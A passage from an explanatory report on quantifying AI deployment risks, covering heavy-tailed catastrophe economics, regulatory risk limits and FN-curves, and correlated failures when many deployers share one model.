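William Nordhaus, another climate economist, objected that the theorem needs more than a heavy tail. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, shows that either the tail must be very heavy or people must be very averse to risk, and that the harm from losing the last of one's consumption must have no limit. That last condition leads to absurd choices. A society with such preferences would pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid that had a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of hitting the Earth, and it would pay the same if the chance were 1 in 10 to the power of a million.

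Nordhaus also looked for very heavy tails in economic history, using data on how far output per person fell over ten-year periods in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. Falls of more than 50% made up about 1% of the observations. The sizes of the falls roughly fitted a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 4.2, or 2.4 for falls of more than 70%. He calculates that with an exponent of 3, the theorem would apply only if risk aversion were at least 4, which is higher than economists normally observe.

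That threshold looks too high by one. If the exponent has its usual meaning, as in the formula above, the average value of an extra unit is already infinite when risk aversion equals the exponent. The historical evidence still supports Nordhaus, but an exponent of 2.4 for the worst collapses is uncomfortably close to Weitzman's risk aversion of 2. Wars and revolutions since 1950 may also be a poor guide to a catastrophe worse than any of them.

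His objection about policy is more useful to an assessor. Weitzman's model contains no choice between policies. If the expected loss is infinite but no available policy would prevent the worst outcomes, those outcomes give no reason to prefer one policy to another. Nordhaus illustrates a practical test with building rules near an earthquake fault. Planners first work out how far from the fault people may build if they consider only earthquakes likely to happen once a century, then repeat this for rarer and rarer earthquakes. If the distance settles at 100 metres, the planners can ignore even rarer earthquakes. If it keeps growing, to 200, 400 and then 1,000 metres, no distance is best. A provider could do the same with hazard B by checking whether its choice of safeguards changes when it considers attacks that kill a million people, then ten million, and so on.

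Weitzman had answered an earlier version of these objections in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009). He cared less about the infinity than about how much the recommended policy depends on guesses about extreme damage. Models with similar damage estimates for a small rise in temperature can have very different estimates for a large one. Analysts had chosen the usual formula mainly because it was familiar. Weitzman added that Nordhaus's own climate models used the same kind of preferences.

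Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, reviewed the criticisms and found that most can be answered by changing the model. If money spent today has only some probability of improving the future, as is realistic for climate change, the infinity can reappear whatever policy a government chooses. Even if physics limits warming, as Nordhaus argued, that doesn't limit losses. Millner points out that the standard damage formulas leave people with something to consume even at the temperature where blood boils.

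The remaining criticism concerns preferences. Millner shows that a modest change to the formula for well-being makes the average finite and, for plausible values, not very sensitive to the tail. The dispute then shifts from statistics to how bad the end of a civilisation would be, a question Millner thinks economists have neglected. Asking people what they would pay doesn't settle it, because he also shows that a society can count a catastrophe as infinitely bad even when none of its members does.

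For hazard B, the theorem is mainly a warning. An assessor who counts only deaths gets a finite answer, because the population is finite, but one who also counts the loss of all future generations has to put a value on that loss, and that value may determine the outcome of the whole assessment.

### When tiny probabilities take over

Suppose someone tells the provider that its model has a one in a trillion chance each year of ending a future in which 10¹⁶ people would have lived. The expected loss is 10,000 lives a year, 2,000 times that of hazard B. A provider that minimises expected harm should move its safety budget to this threat, although nobody can test the claim. If the provider hesitates, the claimant can raise the expected loss a thousandfold by claiming that 10¹⁹ people would have lived.

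The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) traces the difficulty to a game that Nicolas Bernoulli described in 1713. A player flips a coin until it lands heads, and wins $2 if that happens on the first flip, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possible result adds $1 to the average winnings, so the average is infinite. Someone who maximises average winnings should therefore pay any price to play, but almost nobody would.

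A rule that avoids this is hard to find. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket for ten years that has a 99.9% chance of working. This seems a good trade, and so does the next one, for 100 years at a slightly lower probability. After 50,000 such trades, the person holds a ticket for an extremely long life that has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and dies that night.

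Beckstead and Thomas prove that any way of ranking such gambles has one of three flaws. A "reckless" ranking places any chance of a big enough good, however small, above a certain good. A "timid" ranking allows someone to refuse an enormous improvement because of a tiny extra risk. The third flaw is that A can rank above B, and B above C, without A ranking above C. The same holds for harms, where a reckless official would accept a certain disaster to avoid a minute chance of a sufficiently greater one.

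**One option is to accept the consequence.** Anyone who minimises expected harm and puts no limit on how bad an outcome can be is reckless in this sense. The advantage is consistency, since two risks with the same expected deaths always count equally. The disadvantage is that the least testable claims get the most attention. A sceptical assessor can reply that a claim about 10¹⁶ lives should be given a far lower probability than one in a trillion, but the claimant can always name a larger number of lives.

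An assessor could limit the harm by treating every catastrophe above some size as equally bad. But with a limit of a million deaths, a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone on Earth would count as half as bad as a 1 in 500 chance of killing a million people. Beckstead and Thomas doubt that harm has such a limit, since an extra year of suffering seems to matter no less when many others came before it.

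**One option is to ignore very small probabilities.** Most people probably do this, but they disagree about what counts as small. In the eighteenth century, the naturalist Buffon proposed ignoring anything below 1 in 10,000, which would exclude hazard B. The philosopher Bradley Monton has suggested a threshold of about 1 in 2 quadrillion for himself, which would include it. The result also depends on the time period, as it does with a matrix score. A threshold of 1 in 100,000 would include hazard B if its probability is measured over a year, but not over a month.

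Ignoring every probability below a threshold can also rule out ordinary precautions. The chance of a fatal crash on one short car journey is below one in a million, so a driver who ignored probabilities that small would never fasten a seatbelt. In *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, Kokotajlo (2018) finds it difficult to dismiss projects that protect the distant future without also dismissing seatbelts, voting and safer nuclear reactors. He also warns against the opposite mistake of prioritizing a one in a quadrillion chance of preventing extinction over everything else.

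**Giving more weight to bad outcomes.** In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), the philosopher Lara Buchak argues that a rational person may care about the spread of a gamble's outcomes as well as their average. The calculation starts from the worst outcome and adds each improvement multiplied by a weight r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well. A cautious person might use r(p) = p². For hazard B, the probability of a year without an attack is 99.995%, and its square is about 99.99%. The attack therefore gets a weight of about 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 20,000, and hazard B counts as 10 deaths a year.

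Doubling the weight of a catastrophe is a reasonable way to express caution, but it also doubles the weight of the one-in-a-trillion claim, so for harms it makes that problem slightly worse. The total also depends on how hazards are grouped. With the same function, one warehouse robot counts as 0.75 deaths a year, while two independent robots count as 1.5 if rated separately and 1.375 if rated together. A company could therefore lower its total by merging entries in its risk register.

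None of these problems justifies ignoring hazard B. Aviation regulators act on probabilities far smaller than 1 in 20,000. The worry about far-fetched disasters is strongest when both the probability and the size of the loss are invented, and an assessor can handle some of those cases by requiring evidence before entering a number.

### Limits for one person

Regulators of dangerous industries usually put a ceiling on risk before they compare costs and benefits. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), divides risks into three regions in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). Unacceptable risks are ruled out whatever their benefits, barring exceptional circumstances. Broadly acceptable risks usually need no further action. Between the two, a company may run a "tolerable" risk only if it has made the risk as low as reasonably practicable.

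The boundaries are yearly probabilities of death for one person. A risk above 1 in 1,000 is unacceptable for nearly all workers, and a risk above 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable for members of the public who have it imposed on them. A risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable for anyone. HSE first suggested the two upper limits for nuclear power stations. It says they "rarely bite" because most industries do much better. In construction, for instance, about 1 in 21,000 workers died in 1999/2000.

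The limits work well for hazard D. If 100 workers share the warehouse and the danger equally, each has a 1 in 200 chance of dying in a year, which is five times the limit for workers. But the limits fail for hazard B, which could kill 100,000 people at once. If the victims could be anyone in a country of 70 million, each person's risk is 1 in 14 million a year, which counts as broadly acceptable.

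The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission chose a relative limit in 1986. Under its safety goals, a reactor should add no more than 0.1% to a neighbour's existing risk of being killed in an accident. This avoids choosing an absolute probability, but it also limits the risk to each individual, so it would miss hazard B.

Aviation rules instead limit each way in which an aircraft can fail. The worse the result, the rarer the failure must be:

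| Result of the failure | Maximum probability per flight hour |
|---|---|
| Major | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | 1 in 1 billion |

Regulators derived the last figure from accident rates. They found that large aircraft had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and that faults in aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. They wanted new designs to do no worse, which meant at most one such accident per 10 million hours. They then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic system failures and divided the allowance equally among them. The rules also forbid any design in which a single failure is catastrophic, however improbable.

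If the general-purpose model runs all year, hazard B has a probability of about 1 in 175 million per hour, nearly six times the limit for a catastrophic failure. That limit was written for the loss of a single aircraft. Some laws and company policies on AI set their own limits.

### Limits for many deaths at once

Safety engineers use a frequency-number curve, or FN-curve, to limit accidents that kill many people at once. The horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis shows how often accidents kill N or more people. Both scales are logarithmic. A regulator can draw a limit line on the same chart, and an installation passes if its whole curve stays on or below the line.

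HSE gives one point on such a line, treating an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is more than 1 in 5,000 a year. The figure comes from a study of industrial sites at Canvey Island on the Thames. Parliament discussed the risk there, and ministers judged it just tolerable after improvements. HSE applies the criterion to a single major industrial activity and warns that it may not suit other dangers, such as a burst dam or a crush in a stadium.

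The limit line needs a slope as well as a point. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for inspectors of major chemical sites and since withdrawn, assumes a slope of −1, so an accident with ten times as many deaths must be ten times as rare. Dutch practice uses a slope of −2, so such an accident must be a hundred times as rare. Here are both slopes, starting from the UK point.

| Deaths in one event | Limit with slope −1 | Limit with slope −2 |
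|---|---|---|
| 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 a year | 1 in 5,000 a year |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 a year | 1 in 2 million a year |
| 100,000 or more | 1 in 10 million a year | 1 in 20 billion a year |
| Hazard B (1 in 20,000 a year) | 500 times over | 1 million times over |

The five-by-five grid rated the same hazard green. Extending HSE's criterion this way is only an illustration, because HSE never meant it for AI models or for accidents 2,000 times as deadly as the one it was written for. But the conclusion doesn't depend on exactly where the line is drawn. Even under the original limit, not tightened for the extra deaths, hazard B would be within the limit by only a factor of four.

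With a slope of −1, the limit for a hazard that always kills the same number of people is 0.01 expected deaths a year, whatever that number is. The robot is 50 times over that limit and hazard B is 500 times over, so the line ranks them in the same order as expected harm does. A slope of −2 adds the judgement that 1,000 deaths in one accident are much worse than 1,000 separate deaths. People react more strongly to large accidents, and a large enough one can destroy the services that survivors depend on, but each victim loses as much either way. In guidance it has since withdrawn, HSE noted that researchers had questioned such extra weighting, and it told inspectors to rely on expected deaths instead.

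In Britain, a company whose risk is below the limit but still in the tolerable region must adopt a safeguard unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The withdrawn guidance valued preventing one death at about £1.65 million in 2008 and mentioned a suggestion that a company should accept costs of up to ten times the benefit. On those figures, the company could have to spend up to about £82 million a year on a safeguard that eliminated hazard B. Above the limit, it would have to act almost regardless of cost, at least where individuals are in danger. HSE's policy at the time was not to enforce reductions in risks that were unacceptable only because of the number of people who might die together.

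### Why a limit line can contradict itself

FN-lines have a mathematical fault. Evans and Verlander (1997) argue in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* that these lines can lead to unreasonable and inconsistent decisions. Evans and Høj (2023) set out the proof in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*.

Whether an installation meets an FN-line depends only on the point where its curve comes closest to the line or rises furthest above it. If F(n) is how often accidents kill n or more people and C(n) is the limit on that frequency, the largest value of F(n)/C(n) must not exceed 1.

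Consistency requires that if two installations are each exactly at their limit, the pair is exactly at the combined limit. Suppose the limit is C(n) = 1/n. One installation has an accident that kills 10 people once every 10 years, and another has an accident that kills 100 people once every 100 years. The ratio of accident frequency to the limit is 0.1 × 10 = 1 for the first and 0.01 × 100 = 1 for the second, so both are just tolerable.

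If the two installations are assessed together, the combined limit is 2/n. Accidents that kill 10 or more people happen 0.11 times a year, which gives a ratio of 0.11 × 10 / 2 = 0.55. For accidents that kill 100 or more, the ratio is 0.01 × 100 / 2 = 0.5. The largest ratio is 0.55, so the pair is well within the limit, although neither installation has changed. An operator could therefore make room for extra risk just by submitting two sites as one.

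The test can also fail the safer of two plants and pass the more dangerous one. On the UK line with a slope of −1, a plant whose only possible accident kills 50 people once every 4,900 years fails, although it has only about 0.01 expected deaths a year. A plant whose accident frequencies stay just below the line at every death toll from one to 1,000 passes, with about 0.075 expected deaths a year.

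Evans and Verlander would instead minimise expected disutility, the average harm after weighting each size of accident as society thinks it deserves. Average harms can be added across sites, so joining two sites does not change the total. But someone still has to choose the weights, and for the largest catastrophes the average again depends on the tail of the distribution. A limit line is easier to defend as an alarm than as a way to compare two plants. Hazard B is so far over the line that the inconsistency, a factor of about two in the example, does not affect that result.

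### Averaging only the worst years

Banks face a similar problem with rare, ruinous losses, and their regulators increasingly use a measure called expected shortfall. To calculate it, an assessor chooses a fraction of years, such as the worst 5%, and averages the losses in that group. An older measure, value at risk, gives only the smallest loss in that group.

| Measure | Hazard B | Hazard D |
|---|---|---|
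| Expected deaths a year | 5 | 0.5 |
| Value at risk (edge of the worst 5% of years) | 0 | 1 |
| Expected shortfall, worst 5% of years | 100 | 1 |
| Expected shortfall, worst 0.1% of years | 5,000 | 1 |

Value at risk misses hazard B completely, because an attack happens in far fewer than 5% of years. Expected shortfall shows how serious the hazard is, and a provider could use this measure to compare safeguards that mainly affect the worst outcomes.

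Expected shortfall relies entirely on the part of the distribution with the least evidence. If the number of deaths follows a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1.1, the expected shortfall for the worst 5% of years rises from 100 to almost 800, and no available data could show which figure is right. The result in the table also changes fiftyfold depending on the fraction of worst years chosen.

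### Deciding without probabilities

Other rules avoid the problem by leaving probability out. Under minimax regret, a decision-maker compares each option with the best one for each way things could turn out, then chooses the option whose largest shortfall, or "regret", is smallest. Suppose releasing the general-purpose model would save 1,000 lives a year through better medicine.

| Option | Regret if someone would use the model in an attack | Regret if nobody would |
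|---|---|---|
| Release the model | 99,000 lives | 0 |
| Withhold the model | 0 | 1,000 lives |

The largest regret is 99,000 for releasing the model and 1,000 for withholding it, so a provider minimizing its largest regret should withhold the model. Expected harm favors release, since the 1,000 lives saved outweigh the 5 expected deaths. The regret rule would still favor withholding the model if the chance of an attack were one in a trillion.

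Minimax regret is most attractive when nobody can defend any probability. But its result depends more on which possibilities someone thought to list than on any evidence about them. If a third is added, in which the model is the only way to stop a pandemic that would kill a million people, withholding the model has the largest regret. Under this rule, the provider should then release it, even if the pandemic is less probable than the attack.

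The precautionary principle also calls for action before the probabilities are clear. Under the version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. For hazard B, this means the provider can't refuse an affordable safeguard because the figure of 1 in 20,000 is disputed. Few people would object to that, but the principle doesn't determine how much to spend or when to withhold the model.

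A stronger version forbids an activity until its supporters show that it won't cause a catastrophe. Weitzman described his theorem as a very strong form of a generalised precautionary principle, and HSE believes that society finds some consequences too extreme to accept, however unlikely. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the strong version forbids every option, including doing nothing. By his reasoning, it would forbid both releasing the model, which might enable an attack, and withholding it, which might leave people without a defence against one.

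The philosopher Stephen Gardiner offered a narrower version in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). Under it, decision-makers should avoid the worst outcome when they have no reliable probabilities, care relatively little about what they could gain beyond the safe option, and can't accept some possible outcomes of the other options. This version avoids Sunstein's objection because it applies only where a safe option exists. For hazard B, the provider would have to show that withholding the model wouldn't risk a comparable catastrophe, and that people could do without the medical benefits. The provider could reasonably fail to show the second point if the model saved 1,000 lives a year, but not if the model mainly wrote advertisements.

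## Adding up risk across deployments that share a model

A single hospital would find nothing alarming about hazard C, the triage model. The model has a 0.5% chance of failing seriously there each year, which is likelihood 3. If the hospital grades such a failure as serious (severity 3), the score is 3 × 3 = 9, which is amber. The other 999 hospitals that use the model could each correctly enter the same score.

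The average is 1,000 × 0.005 = 5 failures a year whether the hospitals fail separately or all together. An assessor who simply adds up the harm, as they would for the hiring tool's rejected applicants, would therefore miss that ambulances can go to another hospital when one fails, but not when all 1,000 fail at once.

A risk register has one row per hazard, with no place to record how the copies behind a row depend on each other or how rows are linked. If the hiring tool and the triage model both run on the general-purpose model in hazard B, one flaw in that model could cause several of the listed hazards at once. Jackson and colleagues point out that Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of which events make others more probable, can represent such links. Using one still requires estimating the probabilities for every link.

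### The beta factor

Nuclear engineers faced this problem early because they rely on backups, which a common-cause failure can defeat. Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* traces the first guideline on modelling such failures to the 1975 reactor safety study.

The simplest model has one extra number, β, the share of a component's failures that come from a common cause. If a component fails with probability Q, then:

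- the probability that it fails because of a common cause is β × Q;
- the probability that it fails on its own is (1 − β) × Q.

Suppose each of two cooling pumps has a 0.5% chance of not starting in an emergency. If their failures are independent, both fail with probability 0.005², or 1 in 40,000. If β, the share of each pump's failures that come from a shared cause, is 10%, a shared cause disables both with probability 0.05%. The total chance that both fail is then about 1 in 1,900, so the second pump adds far less protection than the first calculation suggested.

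With the same β, hazard C looks like this:

| | Independent failures | β = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures a year, one hospital at a time | 5 | 4.5 |
| Average failures a year, all hospitals together | 0 | 0.5 |
| Total | 5 | 5 |
| Chance a year that all 1,000 fail together | practically nil | 1 in 2,000 |

"Practically nil" here means a probability with more than 2,000 zeros after the decimal point. The joint event has a 1 in 2,000 chance, or 0.05%, which is likelihood 2, and losing triage across the country is severity 5. It scores 2 × 5 = 10, also amber, and appears in the register only if someone thinks to add it.

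The joint event is green if β is below 2% and red if β is above 20%. Expected harm changes with β only if the assessor gives simultaneous failures extra weight, as the steeper limit lines for mass-casualty accidents do.

### Is 10% a reasonable guess?

For hardware, engineers often estimate β from a checklist. Under IEC 61508, an international standard for functional safety, they answer questions about design and operation, and the total score determines β. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) adapts this approach to software. It describes a common-cause failure as the combination of a shared cause and a coupling mechanism that makes the cause act on several components at once.

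Identical copies of a model share every flaw in it, so 10% could be much too low. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) puts the failure correlation of AI agents on one base model near one, the maximum. Hospitals also have local failures, such as a broken data feed or poor nurse training, and these lower β. Setting β for hazard C therefore requires knowing what share of failures comes from the model and what share from individual hospitals.

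PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a software manual, states that the model assumes every component in the group fails when the common cause occurs. This assumption is crude too, because a real flaw might show up only in hospitals with many elderly patients. Suppose each common cause disables 300 hospitals on average instead of 1,000. To account for the same 10% of failures, it would have to strike about once in 600 years rather than once in 2,000. If losing 300 hospitals at once still counts as a national collapse, the higher frequency raises the score to 3 × 5 = 15, which is red, even though the disaster is smaller.

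### Programs written separately that fail together

The obvious defence is to use different systems. In the 1980s, some software engineers hoped to make critical programs safer by having separate teams write several versions and letting the versions vote. This works best if the versions fail independently, an assumption Knight and Leveson tested in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

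Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system. The researchers told them not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million more. Six programs never failed, and the rest succeeded more than 99% of the time. But on 1,255 of the million tests, at least two programs failed. Based on the programs' individual failure rates, this would have happened on only about 126 tests if failures were independent. Eight programs failed together on two of the tests.

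The students hadn't copied each other. Four of them assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was the same as comparing the angles, which goes wrong when a computer rounds its numbers. Programs from both universities shared faults, and so did the one by the most experienced real-time programmer. When some supporters of the method objected to the study, Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that critics had made inaccurate statements about it. The original paper claimed only that voting might be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that it was useless.

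In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI in place of students. They made 69 attempts using combinations of 23 models, five coding tools and three programming languages. Of these, 48 passed the first 200 tests. In the million-test run, two or more programs failed together 429 times, against 115 expected. Many of the programs made the same geometrical mistake, drawing a circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle around them.

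Voting still helped, as the average group of three failed 131 times, compared with 387 for the average program. However, one very bad program accounted for more than half of all the individual failures, and two sound programs can outvote a bad one. Voting doesn't correct a mistake that most of the group shares, and the worst groups still failed 419 times.

### Different models, same wrong answers

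Language models from different companies also tend to make the same mistakes. The largest comparison, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), used existing test results for 349 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 71 models on another. When two models were both wrong on a question in the first set, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had chosen at random. In the second set, they did so about 60% of the time, compared with 33% at random.

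Models also tend to make the same errors on legal questions and in forecasts. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three models had an average correlation of 0.77 over 568 questions, compared with the usual range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

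Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, turned such correlations into a number of independent opinions. For n models whose errors have an average correlation r:

Independent votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Nine models from seven families had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes them equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes. Adding more models like these could not raise this number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas independent errors would produce fewer than one such question on average. "Wrong" means disagreeing with most of 100 human readers, so some of the 51 answers may be defensible.

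Even a good estimate of r doesn't determine how often all the models fail at once. Suppose three models answer four questions, each gets two wrong, and each pair has exactly one missed question in common. The pairwise figures are the same whether that question is the same for all three pairs, so all the models fail on it, or different for each pair, so the three never fail together.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found this gap in practice. All 67 models in the study, from 21 providers, failed on the same 17 of 330 maths questions, or 5.2%. A standard calculation from the pairwise correlations predicted about 2%. Because this result rests on only 17 questions, the true excess could be considerably smaller or larger.

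Buying a model from a second company gives less protection against shared failures than it appears to. Kim and colleagues found that models make more similar errors when they come from the same company, but also when they are more accurate, whoever built them. In simulated financial markets, *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that two capable models from different companies were more correlated than two weak ones from the same company. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) likewise warns that counting providers may overstate diversity.

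None of these tests involved triage, and models that agree on an exam's trick questions might not fail on the same patients. The tests are better evidence about shared misjudgements than about outages, since two companies' servers can fail separately. For hazard C, the results mean that an assessor shouldn't set the joint risk for two different models to zero without testing both on the same cases.

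### One applicant and ten employers

A shared model also changes who suffers from its mistakes. Suppose a qualified person applies to ten employers, each with a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting them.

| | Ten independent tools | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Average wrongful rejections per applicant | 2 | 2 |
| Chance of at least one | 89% | 20% |
| Chance that all ten wrongly reject | about 1 in 10 million | 1 in 5 |

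When employers use independent screening tools, nearly every applicant is screened out by at least one employer, but almost nobody is screened out by all of them. If the employers share a model, they all screen out the same fifth of applicants and nobody else. Each employer's risk register has the same entry in both cases.

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, call rejection by everyone a "systemic failure". To measure it, they divide the observed rate by the rate expected if the systems failed independently. In the table, that ratio is 0.2 / 0.2¹⁰, or nearly 2 million. In their experiments, training different systems on the same data reliably raised the ratio. Building them on the same foundation model, a large model that developers adapt to many tasks, had mixed effects. Retraining only a final layer made outcomes more alike than adjusting the whole model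 did. A shared supplier is therefore a reason to measure the ratio, but isn't enough to establish how high it is.

Shared suppliers are common in hiring. According to *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023), more than 60% of the Fortune 100, the largest US companies by revenue, used the same service to screen CVs.

Employers can lose from this too. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that take turns to hire one person each. Each firm can use its own imperfect ranking of the candidates or buy a more accurate one that is available to both. If both buy it, the second firm must take the next name on the same list and loses the benefit of an independent ranking. Each firm does better by buying the shared ranking, whether or not the other does, yet under some conditions the two people hired are worse on average than if neither firm had bought it.

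### How many people a shared model really excludes

Hedden and Raghavan (2026) point out in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that if the numbers of jobs and candidates are fixed, the same number of people end up without a job whether or not firms share a model, because a firm whose first choice has gone elsewhere hires its second. The one-in-five figure therefore doesn't mean that shared models cause unemployment. Sharing a model does change who misses out, but Hedden and Raghavan argue that it is far from clear that a shared model is more likely to exclude a whole social group. It may even make discrimination easier to check for, because there is only one ranking to examine.

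They are more persuaded by the argument that many different algorithms use more information than one. A single system that combined them all could do as well or better, but they doubt whether anyone could build it in practice.

The simulations by Kim and colleagues support both sides. In the first, 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms chose at random, 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none, and if all the firms shared one model, 75% would get none. But when firms filled their vacancies and applicants chose between offers, the applicants who were hired got jobs they liked better under a shared model, because those ranked highest could choose among the jobs.

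This reply applies only when what is being allocated is scarce. Jobs are limited, but nobody has to lose a disability benefit so that someone else can receive one. If ten public bodies wrongly refuse the same claimant because they share a model, no other claimant gains. Even in hiring, the fixed number of jobs does not help disabled applicants if the shared model rejects them every time. For hazard A, the register should therefore record how many employers use the tool and how often several of them reject the same person.

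### A shared flaw and a shared trigger

In ordinary software, two common causes can have very different effects. On 21 October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (2026). Word of the flaws had leaked early. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily restricted access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). By 26 October, attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) found no reports of mass exploitation.

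On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines, which Microsoft estimated was less than 1% of all Windows machines. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, hospitals postponed operations, and staff had to repair many of the machines by hand.

Ranking these two cases by market share would have put their joint risks in the wrong order. Both had a shared cause, but the failures spread differently. An attacker has to reach each PHP site separately, which gave operators some time to install the fix or block the attack. CrowdStrike's own update system delivered the fault to every connected machine within about an hour and a half. For hazard C, the assessor should ask both how many copies there are and who can change all 1,000 at once.

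The PHP case also shows that a precaution can be a common cause of disruption. The sites that restricted access were responding to the same warning, whether or not anyone had attacked them. If the triage model's provider announced a dangerous flaw, 1,000 hospitals might switch the model off on the same afternoon. The hospitals' risk registers should include that event and a plan for working without the model.

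A run of failures doesn't prove a common cause, though. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights across the country. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes...* (2026) that the government and the companies had found no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the failures.

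Coincidence is more plausible than it may seem. If 50 outages of that size happened at random each year (an invented figure), there would be about a 15% chance of a calendar week with five or more. There may still have been a weaker connection, because organisations were hurrying to fix flaws that AI had found, and hurried fixes can break things. The US director of national intelligence blamed such patching for the security agency's outage. To establish a common cause, an investigator has to find the component or trigger that the failures share, not just show that they happened close together.

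### Why insurers worry

Suppose an insurer covers all 1,000 hospitals and pays €1 million for each failure. It expects to pay €5 million a year. If the failures are independent, a reserve of €15 million is enough in all but about one year in 14,000. If β is 10%, the insurer owes €1 billion about once in 2,000 years. EU law requires insurers to hold enough capital to survive 199 years out of 200, so the requirement does not cover a loss this rare.

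*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) cites Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who said that insurers may be able to absorb one client's large loss but can't easily price the failure of an AI provider that serves many clients. Insurers can map which buildings lie in a hurricane's path, but a bad model update has no such path and no obvious scale of severity.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) lists other ways AI losses can accumulate. A court ruling could widen the liability of thousands of businesses that have never had an outage, and a provider could withdraw a model that many businesses rely on. A provider with several model families that have different weaknesses reduces the danger, but this doesn't help against an attack that works on every company's models or a flaw in a protocol that nearly all AI agents use.

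The cautious response is to give no discount for size. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* recommends that a firm running many agents on one base model add up their risk charges in full, as if all the agents could have their worst losses at the same time. This is safe but expensive, and it overcharges hospitals whose failures mostly have causes other than the shared model.

Insurers also face this problem in their own work. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) warns that if several insurers use the same foundation model to estimate risks, an error in it affects all their calculations at once. Buying from different vendors doesn't help if the vendors all build on that model.

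### Who can see the joint risk

| Who | What they can see | What they need to record |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer | Failures at its own site | The base model, version, prompts and tools behind each system, including systems from suppliers |
| Provider | All customers of its own product | Which customers run which version, when each update went out, and the cause of every failure |
| Insurer | Claims from its own clients | The base model behind each insured system, and claims sorted by model |
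| Regulator | Incidents across providers, if they report them | Reports that name the model and version, and results from testing several models on the same cases |

The provider of the triage model is best placed to add the missing row. Article 9 of the AI Act requires the provider to judge the system's overall residual risk, and that judgement would arguably be incomplete if it left out the failure of every copy. But a provider doesn't know who a competitor's customers are. If two triage products run on the same general-purpose model, only that model's developer, a regulator or a well-informed insurer could know that they share it. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* proposes that regulators audit correlations across a population of models, as financial regulators monitor links between banks.

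The provider can't estimate β from past disasters because joint failures are too rare. In eight years, it would expect about 40 failures at individual hospitals and have a 99.6% chance of seeing no joint failure, so it could report that β is zero. A better method is to count how many of the individual failures had a cause that could have affected every hospital. If four of the 40 came from a flaw that was present in every copy but happened to do harm in only one place, the estimate of β is 10%. This is too high if the flaw needed unusual local conditions to do harm, but it gives the provider shared flaws to investigate before the first disaster.

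### What diversity costs

Suppose half the hospitals switch to a second triage model with the same failure rate and its own common causes. The chance that all 1,000 hospitals fail together in a year falls from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 4 million, but the chance that at least 500 fail together doubles to 1 in 1,000, because either model could fail. Whether the switch is an improvement depends on how well the remaining hospitals could cope. If a tenth of the common causes lie in something both models share, the chance that all 1,000 fail together rises to about 1 in 20,000.

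The second model may also be worse. If it fails at 0.8% of hospitals a year instead of 0.5%, using both models raises the average number of failures from 5 to 6.5 a year, a definite increase in exchange for protection against a rare event. Hospitals that use different models also can't all benefit from one repair or split the cost of developing one system.

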